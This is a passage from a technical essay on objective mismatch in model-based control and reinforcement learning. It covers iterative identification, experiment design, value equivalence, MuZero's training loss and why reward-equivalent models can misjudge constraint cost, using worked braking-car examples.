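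A constrained learner could use the same arrangement, with a separate fitting criterion for the constraint and a test that can block an update. The stability test covers much less than a CMDP requires, since a stable braking controller can still stop a car too late to avoid hitting a wall.

### Why the rounds can end in the wrong place

Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995), in *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes*, showed that when the model is too simple, repeated rounds of identification and control design need not converge even to a local minimum of the penalty on the real system. To see how this can happen in a small example without dynamics, suppose an input $u$ produces the real output $y = u^2$, but the model is a straight line, $y = \theta u$. The engineer wants an output near 1 without using too much input, so they minimize $(1-y)^2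 + 0.5u^2$.

At any input $u$, the fit gives $\theta = u$, and the model reproduces the measured output exactly. The best input according to the model is then $\theta/(\theta^2+0.5)$. Starting from $u=1$, successive rounds give inputs of 0.667, 0.706 and 0.707, where they stop with a penalty of 0.5. An input of 0.866 would have a lower penalty of 0.4375. The model has no prediction error at the final input, but the real output rises twice as fast with the input there as the model predicts, so the model underestimates the benefit of a larger input.

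A binding constraint can make the rounds oscillate. Suppose the engineer instead wants the largest output that stays within a limit of 0.6. Using the model fitted at $u=1$, the engineer chooses an input of 0.6, and the real output is a safe 0.36. Using the model refitted at $u=0.6$, the engineer chooses an input of 1, and the output is 1.0, far above the limit. The input then alternates between these two values forever, and the output breaks the limit every second round. Moving only halfway from the current input to each new choice gives outputs of 0.64 and then 0.6006. The violations shrink quickly but never disappear in a finite number of rounds, so a safety margin would have to cover them.

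Zang and colleagues warn that the rounds can also diverge, and advise stopping after two or three, when most of the improvement has usually happened. Used this way, the approach worked outside simulation, on an industrial sugar mill and a flexible robot arm. It especially suited process plants, where computers already record thousands of measurements under feedback control and operators dislike switching controllers off for a test.

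Another option is iterative feedback tuning, which does without the model. *Joint Modeling & Control Design* (2004) describes how this method uses closed-loop experiments to estimate how the real penalty changes with each controller setting, then adjusts the settings by gradient descent. In the example above, the measured slope would lead to 0.866. Zang and colleagues report that Hjalmarsson and others proved that the method converges to a local minimum. Later methods keep a model but use Bayesian optimization to select it by the closed-loop penalty measured on the real system. Both approaches have to run imperfect controllers on that system, which is dangerous when they could cause a crash.

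### The case for closed-loop data

Closed-loop data can also help when the model class is correct and the only errors come from noise. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) found in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* that closed-loop identification gives the best controller in this case.

Gevers describes a simulation in which the real system stayed stable for feedback gains below 2.2. From 1,000 samples, the engineer had to find the largest gain that would stabilize every model in a 95% confidence region. Over 100 repetitions, this gain averaged 1.36 with open-loop data and 2.04 with closed-loop data, with standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.14. The output variance was the same in both experiments, so the closed-loop test didn't disturb the output more.

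This test measured how close a controller could safely come to a limit, so it is more relevant to constraints than most. With closed-loop data, the controller could safely reach 93% of the true limit, compared with only 62% with open-loop data. Both figures depend on the model class being correct, because a 95% confidence region around the wrong kind of model may not contain the real system.

Feedback also creates a statistical problem. The controller reacts to noise, so the input and the noise are no longer independent, and the cross terms that dropped out of the bias formula return. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, shows that a wrong noise model then biases the system model too, even if the system model's structure is correct. Deliberately exciting the target signal reduces the problem because it adds input that does not come from the noise. Zang and colleagues found that too little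 excitation often led to stability problems, while too much, at the wrong frequencies, worsened the achieved performance.

A neural planner that learns from its own runs has the same advantage, because its data come from roughly the same controller that will use the model, but it needs deliberate excitation too.

### Spending experiments where accuracy matters

Instead of reweighting data after collecting them, an engineer can plan the experiment so that the data are most precise where the application needs it. For large models in open loop, Gevers gives the approximation

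$$\operatorname{Var} G(\omega) \approx \frac{n}{N}\,\frac{\Phi_v(\omega)}{\Phi_u(\omega)},$$

with $n$ for the order of the model, $N$ for the number of samples and $\Phi_v$ for the noise power. Doubling the input power at a frequency halves the variance there. If $P$ is the covariance matrix of the estimated parameters and $W$ a matrix that describes how much each parameter error matters, the engineer chooses the experiment that minimizes $\operatorname{tr}(WP)$ within a budget for input power.

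The car with an ice sensor shows how much this can save. At 20 metres per second, an error of 1 metre per second squared in a braking constant shifts the predicted stopping distance by about 12.5 metres on ice and by about 3.1 metres on dry road. Suppose that both distances matter equally and each test stop has the same noise variance $\sigma^2$. With $n_i$ stops on ice and $n_d$ on dry road, the engineer minimizes

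$$\operatorname{tr}(WP) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{12.5^2}{n_i} + \frac{3.125^2}{n_d}\right).$$

The best split of 100 stops is 80 on ice and 20 on dry road. Ordinary driving would give one on ice and 99 on dry road, and the total variance would be 64 times as large.

The weights in this example come from the first derivative of the stopping distance, which suits a binding constraint. A design that targets reward would use second derivatives of the reward, like the model-task Hessian, and could call for different test runs. Engineers can also replace the average with a limit at every frequency. Gevers describes one such limit for robust stability, $\operatorname{Var} G(\omega) \le W(\omega)$ for all $\omega$, so high accuracy at one frequency cannot make up for a dangerous error at another.

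*Iterative Model Improvement* (Forgione, 2013) compares two standard forms of the experiment design problem. The classical form maximizes control performance within a limit on how much the experiment may disturb the system. The "least costly" form minimizes the disturbance needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It is attractive in industry, where model development often takes an estimated 75% of the cost of an advanced control project, according to Gevers. *System Identification of Complex and Structured Systems* (Hjalmarsson, 2009) defines the "cost of complexity" as the least experimental effort needed to extract the required information at the required quality. This depends on what the engineer wants to know as well as on how complex the system is.

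All these designs are circular, because the best experiment depends on the system that the engineer is trying to learn. The 80-to-20 split, for instance, used the true braking constants. Engineers usually run a short preliminary experiment, then use the resulting rough model to design a second one. Gevers reports significant savings from this two-step procedure on two benchmark problems, one in process control and one involving a flexible mechanical structure. In 1960 Fel'dbaum proposed a more elegant approach called dual control, in which a single controller balances learning against performance at every moment, but the calculations are intractable even in very simple cases.

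Exaly's *Håkan Hjalmarsson publications by year* lists a 2011 paper on model predictive control, *MPC oriented experiment design*. Constraints complicate the choice of $W$. A small change in the model can switch a constraint from slack to binding, and the best achievable penalty then has a kink where its second derivative does not exist. An experiment designed around a point on the slack side may devote no effort to estimating the parameter that determines whether the limit holds. One way to avoid this is to add a separate precision requirement for each predicted limit, including those that are slack in the preliminary model.

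In machine learning, Wagenmaker and colleagues call the same idea task-optimal exploration. They show that for a range of tasks on linear systems, the agent should maximize a task-specific linear function of the Fisher information, the matrix that measures how much information the data contain about each parameter. Without dynamics, this reduces to classical experiment designs. Control engineers also continue to study input design. A 2025 paper by Parsa, Rojas and Hjalmarsson, listed in KTH's *Publications by Håkan Hjalmarsson*, applies results on a sparse-estimation algorithm to the problem.

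### Neural models and the limits of linearity

Schrama's inequality is the easiest result to apply to neural models, because it needs only the triangle inequality. If constraint cost replaces the penalty, the mismatch bounds the gap that a safety margin has to cover, so the mismatch should be small under the controller that will use the model. The model and controller also depend on each other in neural methods. A weighting computed from one policy can become outdated when the policy changes, and the engineers' rounds of refitting the model and redesigning the controller amount to a schedule for updating it.

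The frequency weighting is harder to transfer. It works because a linear system responds to each frequency independently, so an engineer can specify how accurate the model must be at 45 radians per second without considering what else is in the signal. In a nonlinear system the frequencies interact, and the response can depend on the size of the input and the current state. A neural method therefore has to weight regions of states and actions, which are far more numerous than frequencies and may never have been visited by the controller. The stability test also no longer applies, because it relies on transfer functions for both the system and the model.

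Linearity also allows an engineer to learn about large inputs from small, safe ones. On both dry and icy road, a request for a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared may produce exactly 2. A linear model fitted to these gentle tests predicts that a request for 8 will produce 8. This is right on dry road but wrong on ice, where the tyres lose their grip at 4. Testing at other frequencies would not reveal the error, because it depends on how hard the car brakes. A neural model can represent the loss of grip, but only if its training data include hard braking on ice.

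## Value equivalence as a target for model learning

Control engineers specify the frequencies at which a model must be accurate. For a nonlinear system, a designer can instead specify which calculations the model must get right. A planner that works with value functions uses its model only to compute Bellman updates, so two models that give the same updates are interchangeable for that planner, even if their predictions differ. Methods built on this idea are the most common remedy for objective mismatch among the 46 papers that Wei and colleagues sorted into four families.

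*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* defines the target exactly. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{F}$ a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. Write $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ for the true Bellman operator and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^\pi$ for the one computed with the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to these two sets, if

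$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^\pi f = \mathcal{T}^\pi f \quad\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

The equality has to hold in every state. Suppose the car's model has the correct rewards and the only function in the set is the distance to the wall. The model must then predict the average next distance correctly, but it can predict any speed. Adding speed to the set rules out models that get the average next speed wrong. Similarly, if the set of policies contains only one that always brakes fully, the model can be wrong about coasting.

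The sets of policies and functions determine how much of the environment a model can leave out. Enlarging either set adds equations that the model must satisfy, so the class of acceptable models can shrink but not grow. If the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model satisfies all the equations, and if the model class does not contain the true model, no model in it is acceptable.

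### How far a few functions reach

A designer does not have to list every function of interest. The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so a model with correct rewards that matches a set of functions also matches all their linear combinations. If the car's model matches distance and speed, it also matches distance minus twice the speed, which is how far the car would be from the wall after coasting for two seconds.

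A model that matches the average next state need not match the average of a nonlinear function of that state. Suppose a car's brakes sometimes respond late, so that its next speed is equally likely to be 19.2 or 20 metres per second. A model that always predicts 19.6 has the right average. With 24.5 metres left, the car can stop from 19.2 (which takes 23 metres) but not from 20 (which takes 25), so it fails to stop in time half the time. The model predicts that the car can always stop, because stopping from 19.6 takes about 24 metres.

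The result needs a qualification when the model also learns the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a model could overestimate the reward by 0.9 and underestimate the next state's value by 1, and the errors would cancel for $f$ but not for $2f$. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) avoids this problem by restating the result for combinations whose weights add up to 1.

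Similarly, a model that is correct for every policy that always takes the same action is correct for all policies, because any policy is a mixture of actions in each state. With finitely many actions, the designer therefore needs only one policy per action.

The 2020 paper also bounds how much freedom remains in the transition probabilities. For $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $m$ policies and $k$ functions, with nothing in either set that the others already cover, the acceptable models form a set of dimension at most

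$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big).$$

A coarse version of the car problem has 10 states and two actions, brake and coast. A full transition table has 200 entries, of which 180 are free because the probabilities in each row add up to 1. Two policies and three functions give a bound of $10 \times (20 - 6) = 140$. This bound ignores the row sums. Including them lowers it to 120, as long as no combination of the three functions is constant. Each further function lowers the original bound by 20, because it adds one constraint for each action in each state. With only one policy, it would lower the bound by 10. With two policies and ten functions, the bound is zero and only the true table is left.

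A small set of functions can also be enough if the planner is limited. If the planner represents every value function as a weighted sum of fixed features, a model that matches the true one on those features is just as good for that planner. For instance, a planner that groups states into clusters and gives each cluster one value needs only the probabilities of moving between clusters.

### A likelihood fit outside the class

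A three-state example, adapted from the same paper, shows that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it enters state 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions A and B, and the model class contains only tables in which states 1 and 3 are equally likely to come next.

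| Probability of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalent | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

For action A, the likelihood fit matches the probability of state 2 exactly, because the model class leaves that probability free, and splits the remainder evenly. But states 2 and 3 have the same value under any policy, so planning does not require distinguishing them. Every value function in this problem is a combination of a constant and a function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, so the model only has to get the probability of returning to state 1 right, which the third row does.

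With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing A is worth 6.55 from state 1 and always choosing B is worth 6.10. The likelihood model puts A at 5.71, so its planner chooses B and gives up about 7% of the return. The value-equivalent model chooses A. As a predictor it is terrible, since it gives zero probability to a transition that happens 40% of the time, and a single such transition in the data would make its log-likelihood minus infinity. (It also sends the agent to state 3 far too often, which would matter if state 3 carried a constraint cost.)

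In the original version of the example, action A has true probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. No model in the class is exactly value equivalent, because none can assign state 1 a probability above 0.5. The closest model assigns it 0.5, which still leads to the right action, while the likelihood fit assigns it 0.3, which leads to the wrong action.

Grimm's team also compared the two criteria on three larger problems: a maze of four rooms with 68 states, a game of catching a falling ball with 250 states, and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data with random actions and limited the models' capacity. In the maze and ball game, they routed every transition through a small number of intermediate categories. For the cart and pole, they used neural networks with similarly restricted layers. Over 30 runs per setting, the value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and in the maze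 and ball game their advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited.

All of these tests measured reward. Some used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which a learner would not normally have. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers instead used functions that the agent could represent, so it did not depend on that extra information.

### Proper value equivalence

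Matching single updates for every function forces the model to reproduce the whole environment, including parts that never affect reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the requirement by comparing the result of $k$ updates in a row. Repeated updates turn any starting function into the policy's value function, so in the limit only one condition is left:

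$$\tilde V^\pi = V^\pi \quad\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

This is proper value equivalence, and the designer no longer has to choose functions, only policies. The condition can be checked with a single update, because it holds exactly when the model's update leaves each policy's true value function unchanged ($\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^\pi V^\pi = V^\pi$).

Many models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. If a billboard's colour has no effect on reward, the model may predict any colour. Single-step equivalence for all functions would not allow this, because one of those functions is 1 when the billboard is red and 0 otherwise. *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (2023) considers models that omit some features of the state, and shows that planning with a value-equivalent partial model loses no value.

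Proper value equivalence is enough for optimal planning, and the proof is short. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the best policy according to the model and $\pi$ any other policy. Then

$$V^{\tilde\pi} = \tilde V^{\tilde\pi} \ge \tilde V^{\pi} = V^{\pi}.$$

The equalities hold because the model's value functions are correct, and the inequality holds because $\tilde\pi$ is optimal in the model. So $\tilde\pi$ is optimal in the real environment too. This guarantee holds if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, since an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, because the omitted policy might be the only optimal one, and the model could undervalue it.

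Requiring correct values only for deterministic policies can admit more models than requiring them for all policies. In a version of the four-room maze, Grimm and colleagues found that when they reduced the models' capacity, those trained on the looser requirement led to better plans than those trained on the stricter one.

A model in this class can include moves that are impossible in the real environment. In the same maze, the agent can only move up, down, left or right, but one of the properly value-equivalent models contained many diagonal moves. Under a given policy, moving to a cell with value 0.8 contributes as much to the expected return as an even chance of landing in a cell with value 0.7 or one with value 0.9. The model can replace one transition with the other as long as such changes balance out for every policy in the set.

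The replacement preserves the average return but not the spread of returns. A designer who would prefer a certain 0.8 to the gamble, to avoid bad outcomes, therefore cannot rely on the guarantee. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from proper value equivalence to address this problem. The guarantee's proof also assumes that the planner maximizes reward alone, so it does not cover planning under a limit on constraint cost.

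### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games, is the best-known system that trains its model in this spirit. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built the model from three networks. Applied to a car with a camera, they would work as follows:

1. A representation network compresses the recent images into a hidden (latent) state.
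2. A dynamics network takes the hidden state and a braking action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
3. A prediction network takes a hidden state and returns its value and a policy.

For training, the program takes a recorded sequence, encodes the first images and then runs the dynamics network forward for $K = 5$ steps using the recorded actions. The loss adds up three errors at every step:

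$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r\big(u_{t+k},\hat r^k\big) + \ell^v\big(z_{t+k},\hat v^k\big) + \ell^p\big(\pi_{t+k},\hat p^k\big)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value with a target $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final result; in Atari, it is several steps of observed reward plus an estimate of the reward after that. The third compares the predicted policy with $\pi$, the action probabilities that a tree search produced at that point. The last term keeps the networks' weights small. Training adjusts all three networks together, passing the error back through all five steps.

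None of these terms compares the hidden state with a later image or with the car's true speed and position, and no network reconstructs the images. The hidden state can therefore leave out the billboard without increasing the loss, and it can also leave out the speed unless reward, value or policy depends on it.

To act, MuZero searches a tree of imagined action sequences, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The search usually improves on the policy network's initial output, and its results become training targets for that network.

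Grimm and colleagues worked out how this training relates to proper value equivalence. They analysed a simplified version with squared errors and assumed that the error in the value estimates is reasonably smooth. In that case the expected loss, multiplied by a constant, is at least as large as the squared error in

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^{K}_{\pi} V^\pi = V^\pi,$$

where the subscript and superscript mean $K$ updates under policy $\pi$. Driving the loss down therefore also drives down this error. However, $\pi$ is only the policy that collected the data, and the error is an average over the states which that policy visits. The guarantee of optimal planning needs all deterministic policies, so MuZero's loss does not provide it, and the model may be wrong about policies unlike the one it trained on.

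Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their value functions and adding a loss term for them. On 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of experience, the change improved the median score by a small but significant amount.

MuZero's high scores are weak evidence about its training target. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it outscored SimPLe, the best earlier model-based system, in every game. SimPLe trains its model to predict images, so the result favours value-based training, but the two systems also differ in how they plan and how much data they use. MuZero also beat R2D2, a model-free system, in 42 of 57 games, with a median score of 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2. A version designed to learn from 200 million frames reached 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free alternative.

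Tests of the search provide better evidence about the model itself. In Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as a perfect one, even with 10 seconds of search per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to errors in the model. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, when it just follows its policy network, so a high Atari score does not show that the model would support a long plan.

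### Approximate equivalence and limited capacity

A trained network will rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly. Grimm, Barreto and Singh therefore allow an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each $k$-step update:

$$\big\lVert \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k f - \mathcal{T}_\pi^k f \big\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the norm takes the largest error in any state. Suppose this holds for all policies, with an estimate of each policy's value function in place of $f$, and that every estimate is within $\varepsilon_v$ of the truth. If $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $\tilde\pi$ the policy that is optimal in the model, then

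$$\big\lVert V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \big\rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\,(\varepsilon + 2\gamma^k \varepsilon_v)}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, single-step updates and perfect value estimates, an error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 100, so this bound is useful. If the value estimates are also off by 0.01, the bound rises to about 6.

Comparing several steps at once does not by itself improve the guarantee. For $k = 5$, the denominator is about five times larger, but five steps can also accumulate about five times the error.

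The bound has the advantage of covering every state, including rare ones. But training on samples controls the average error, so a model with a low training loss can still have a large $\varepsilon$ because of its errors on ice.

Limited capacity also changes how many functions a designer should train the model to match. Adding functions brings the set closer to the value functions that the planner needs, but a small model will match each one less accurately. Grimm, Barreto and Singh tested this in the four-room maze with up to 19 functions, whose values they drew at random between −10 and 10. Averaged over ten runs, some of the most restricted models produced better plans when trained to match fewer functions, so adding functions as a precaution can make the controller worse.

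*Between Rate-distortion Theory & Value Equivalence In Model-based Reinforcement Learning* considers the extreme case where the environment is so complex and the agent so limited that the agent cannot identify any exactly value-equivalent model. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat the choice of model in such cases as a lossy compression problem. The designer sets a tolerance $D$ for errors in the Bellman updates, and the agent aims for a model that meets this tolerance while requiring as little information about the environment as possible.

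When $D = 0$ and the sets contain all deterministic policies and their value functions, the agent aims for a properly value-equivalent model, and any policy that is optimal in that model is optimal in the environment. With a larger $D$, the agent has less to learn but gives up some return. The information that the compression discards depends on how the designer measures the error. If the measure is based only on reward, the agent has no reason to keep information that affects only constraint cost.

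## Whether reward-equivalent models preserve constraint cost

In general, they do not. A model can be right about the expected reward of every policy and still predict that a dangerous action has no constraint cost. Three possible next states are enough to show this. Suppose the car brakes late on a road with unpredictable grip:

| Outcome of braking late | Reward value | Cost value | True probability | Probability in the model |
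|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops far from the wall | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stops near the wall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Touches the wall | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The reward still depends only on distance, so touching the wall gives the highest reward. Braking late has an expected reward of 1 both in reality and in the model, but its expected cost is 0.5 in reality and 0 in the model.

Suppose the car can also brake early, with a reward value of 0.9 and no cost, and the budget is 0.1. In the real environment, the best policy brakes late in a fifth of approaches, which uses the whole budget. In the model, late braking has a higher reward value and no cost, so the planner always brakes late and the car hits the wall half the time. Yet the model is properly value equivalent, because it has the correct reward value for both actions and therefore for any mixture of them. As in the earlier two-action example,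 raising the Lagrange multiplier does not help.

A reward-equivalent model can also overestimate constraint cost. If late braking always stopped the car near the wall, a model that predicted the other two outcomes with equal probability would again have the correct reward value, but its planner would mostly avoid this harmless action.

Matching the reward value only requires that the probability of stopping near the wall, plus twice the probability of touching it, equals 1, so the predicted cost can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The reward value would determine the predicted cost if the cost value were a constant plus a multiple of the reward value. For instance, if stopping near the wall had a cost value of 0.5, cost would be half of reward in every state, and a model that predicted one correctly would also predict the other. But designers usually add a separate cost because the reward does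 not track the hazard.

### Adding cost values to the set

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* lets the designer choose which functions a model has to match, and any weighted sum of those functions then matches too. The repair is therefore to add each policy's cost value function to the set. The model also has to predict the immediate cost. With subscripts $r$ and $c$ for the Bellman operators of reward and cost, the two conditions are

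$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_r^\pi V_r^\pi = V_r^\pi \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_c^\pi V_c^\pi = V_c^\pi \quad\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

For late braking, the second condition requires the probability of touching the wall to be 0.5. Only the true probabilities then satisfy the first condition as well. In a larger problem, the model can still leave out anything that affects neither reward nor cost, such as the billboard.

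If both conditions hold for every policy, a policy meets the budget in the model exactly when it does in reality, and it earns the same return in both. The best policy within the budget is therefore the same. "Every policy" has to include randomized ones because a constrained problem may have no deterministic optimal policy, as the example of the car that brakes late one time in five shows. When a problem involves several decisions, a model can be right about every deterministic policy and still be wrong about a randomized one.

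Small errors in the cost updates can also add up. If each update is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the predicted cost value can be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing that the predicted crash cost is within 0.001 of the truth requires an update error of at most 0.00001 in every state.

### Matching reward minus a multiple of cost

A designer might hope to avoid the second condition by training the model on the combined score $r - \lambda c$. With a fixed multiplier, a system like MuZero could use this score as its reward without modification. But the errors in reward and cost can cancel. Let $\delta_r$ be the model's error in a policy's reward value and $\delta_c$ its error in the cost value. Matching the combined value only requires

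$$\delta_r - \lambda\,\delta_c = 0.$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the three outcomes of late braking have combined values of 0, 1 and 0, and the true expected combined value is 0. A model in which the car always stops far from the wall also gives 0, although it underestimates the reward by 1 and the cost by 0.5. A planner therefore cannot use this model to check the cost budget. The model's combined value also stops matching the true one when the multiplier changes. At $\lambda = 1$, the true value is 0.5, but the model still gives 0.

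Matching the combined value at two different multipliers, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, removes the problem. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

$$(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,\delta_c = 0,$$

so the cost error is zero, and the reward error must then be zero as well. The combined value is now correct for every other multiplier too.

This argument is a derivation from the linearity of expected values, not a theorem from the value-equivalence papers, and it rests on four assumptions:

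- **Same policies.** Both matches have to cover the same policies in the same states. A learner normally changes its policy when the multiplier changes, so it may obtain only one equation for each policy.
- **One model.** The transition probabilities, rewards and costs in the model do not depend on the multiplier.
- **One discount factor.** If reward and cost have different discount factors, the combined score has no single Bellman operator.
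- **Exact matches.** If each combined value can be wrong by $\varepsilon$, the cost value can be wrong by $2\varepsilon/|\lambda_1-\lambda_2|$. With multipliers of 1 and 1.1, an error of 0.01 in the combined values allows an error of 0.2 in the cost.

Training on reward and cost separately avoids that last difficulty, because nothing has to be recovered from a small difference between two scores.

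### When the average is not enough

A model with correct expected values can still be wrong about how much outcomes vary. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a single state, two actions and a discount factor of one half. Action A always gives a reward of 0. Action B gives 1 or −1 with equal probability at each step in the real environment, but always gives 0 in the model. Every policy has an expected return of 0 in both the environment and the model, so the model is properly value equivalent. But always choosing B in the real environment produces returns spread evenly between −2 and 2.

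A risk measure assigns a score to a whole distribution of returns. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the worst fraction $\tau$ of returns. For B it is $-2(1-\tau)$, or −1.8 for the worst tenth. An agent that maximizes CVaR should choose A, but the two actions are tied in the model. An extra reward of 0.01 per step for B would make the agent choose B.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a risk measure gives different scores to two reward distributions with the same mean. In a one-step problem, let each of two actions draw its reward from one of these distributions, and let the model replace both distributions with their mean. The model has the correct value for every policy, but the actions are tied in it, so the planner may pick the one with the worse real score. Proper value equivalence is therefore sufficient only for risk measures that depend on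 nothing but the mean. (The paper adds that the score has to increase with the mean. Any sensible measure would, but the model and reality would rank policies the same way even if it did not.)

The loss grows with the planner's aversion to risk. For a measure that ignores the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of returns, with rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the paper gives an example in which the planner loses at least

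$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

CVaR ignores the best $1-\tau$ fraction of returns, so in the example with actions A and B the loss is 1.8 for the worst tenth and 1 for the worst half. The published formula also covers measures that give the best returns some weight, but it gives a positive loss for the plain mean, where the loss must be zero, so it is reliable only in the form above.

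### Matching more than the mean

A model is properly distribution equivalent if it correctly predicts the full distribution of returns for every policy. Any risk measure then gives each policy the same score in the model as in the environment, so a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. For some risk measures, no policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. Even then, if one policy scores at least as well as another from every state in the model, it also does so in the environment.

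Learning such a model exactly is intractable because return distributions come in infinitely many shapes, and a program can store only a limited number of parameters. Even when those parameters can represent a distribution exactly, a Bellman update can turn it into one they cannot represent.

The practical version matches selected statistics of the return, which the paper calls statistical functionals. The designer might choose the first two moments, meaning the average and the average square. They work the same way for cost. If $M_1(s)$ and $M_2(s)$ are the two moments of the cumulative cost from state $s$ under a fixed policy, then

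$$M_2(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c^2 + 2\gamma\, c\, M_1(s') + \gamma^2 M_2(s')\,\big].$$

The right-hand side contains only the first two moments at the next state, so a program can update them without storing the whole distribution. If the model predicts each immediate cost correctly, the designer can add $M_2$ to the set of functions to match, as with the cost value function. The paper proves that a planner can rely on the resulting model for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of the matched statistics. The same reasoning extends to other functions of those statistics, including the variance.

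The mean and variance of cost do not determine its tail, however. Suppose one policy has a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 0.5 in 80% of runs and 3 in the other 20%. Both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, but only the second ever exceeds a limit of 2.5, in 20% of runs.

The paper's grid-world experiments went beyond its theory by using models that matched only the first two moments to plan for CVaR, here the average of the worst half of returns. The three grid worlds were a maze of four rooms, a windy cliff and a frozen lake with holes. In the maze, the agent slipped on 20% of its moves, and certain cells gave a small reward for a successful move but a large penalty for a slip. The average reward for crossing these cells was slightly positive, so only a cautious agent would avoid them. The researchers trained each kind of model 20 times, using 1,000 random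 policies for the matching. The models that matched two moments led to better results than the properly value-equivalent models in all three worlds.

A larger experiment concerned when to exercise stock options. The researchers added different learned models to an existing model-free method and allowed 10,000 interactions with simulated prices. They then tested the policies on real prices of ten Dow stocks from 2016 to 2019, using ten random seeds. The model that matched return statistics outperformed the original method at every CVaR level below about 0.8. The properly value-equivalent model did poorly at low levels, where only the worst returns count. The statistics-matching model's advantage over a likelihood model grew when the researchers increased the number of irrelevant inputs from two to six.

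None of these tasks had a separate cost budget. They represented hazards as losses or negative rewards, so the results support matching more than the mean but do not show how often an agent would exceed a cost limit.

### Limits on tail risk and on probability

For constraint cost, the danger is in unusually high values. Suppose one run in 100 has a cumulative cost of 100 and the rest have none, while the model predicts a cost of 1 in every run. The expected cost is 1 in both cases, so a model with correct cost values can still make this mistake. The average over the worst 1% of runs is 100 in reality and 1 in the model. If the designer allows the cost to exceed 10 in at most one run in 1,000, the policy exceeds that threshold at ten times the allowed rate, but the model predicts that it never will.

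Adding the second moment would show that the cost varies a lot, but would give little information about how often it reaches the limit. The real cost has a variance of 99. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds a tail using only the mean and variance, guarantees only that the cost reaches 10 in at most 55% of runs, when it actually does so in 1%.

The limit on crashes is easier to handle because the car's undiscounted expected cost is the probability of a crash, so a model with correct cost values gives the correct probability. A designer can put other probability limits into the same form by adding the cost so far to the state and defining a new cost that equals 1 on the step where the running total first passes the limit and 0 on every other step. Without discounting, the expected total of this new cost is the probability of breaking the limit, and the designer can match its value functions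 like any others.

This conversion makes the model's learning problem harder. Breaking the limit may take many separate cost events, so the recordings contain fewer violations than cost events. The model also has to track the running total, which a compressed state could otherwise discard.

### What safe world models learn about cost

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, come close to the repair of matching both reward and cost values. Their system, SPOWL, extends TD-MPC2, a planner that works with a compressed state and does not reconstruct its observations. At each step, the model's loss adds up five errors:

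$$\lVert \hat z' - z'\rVert^2 + \ell(\hat r, r) + \ell(\hat Q, Q) + \ell(\hat c, c) + \ell(\hat Q^c, Q^c).$$

The first compares the predicted next latent state with the encoding of the real one. The others compare predictions of reward, reward value, cost and cost value with their targets. The target for the cost value is the observed cost plus a discounted estimate of future cost under the current policy,

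$$Q^c = c + \gamma_c\, \bar Q^c(\hat z', \hat a').$$

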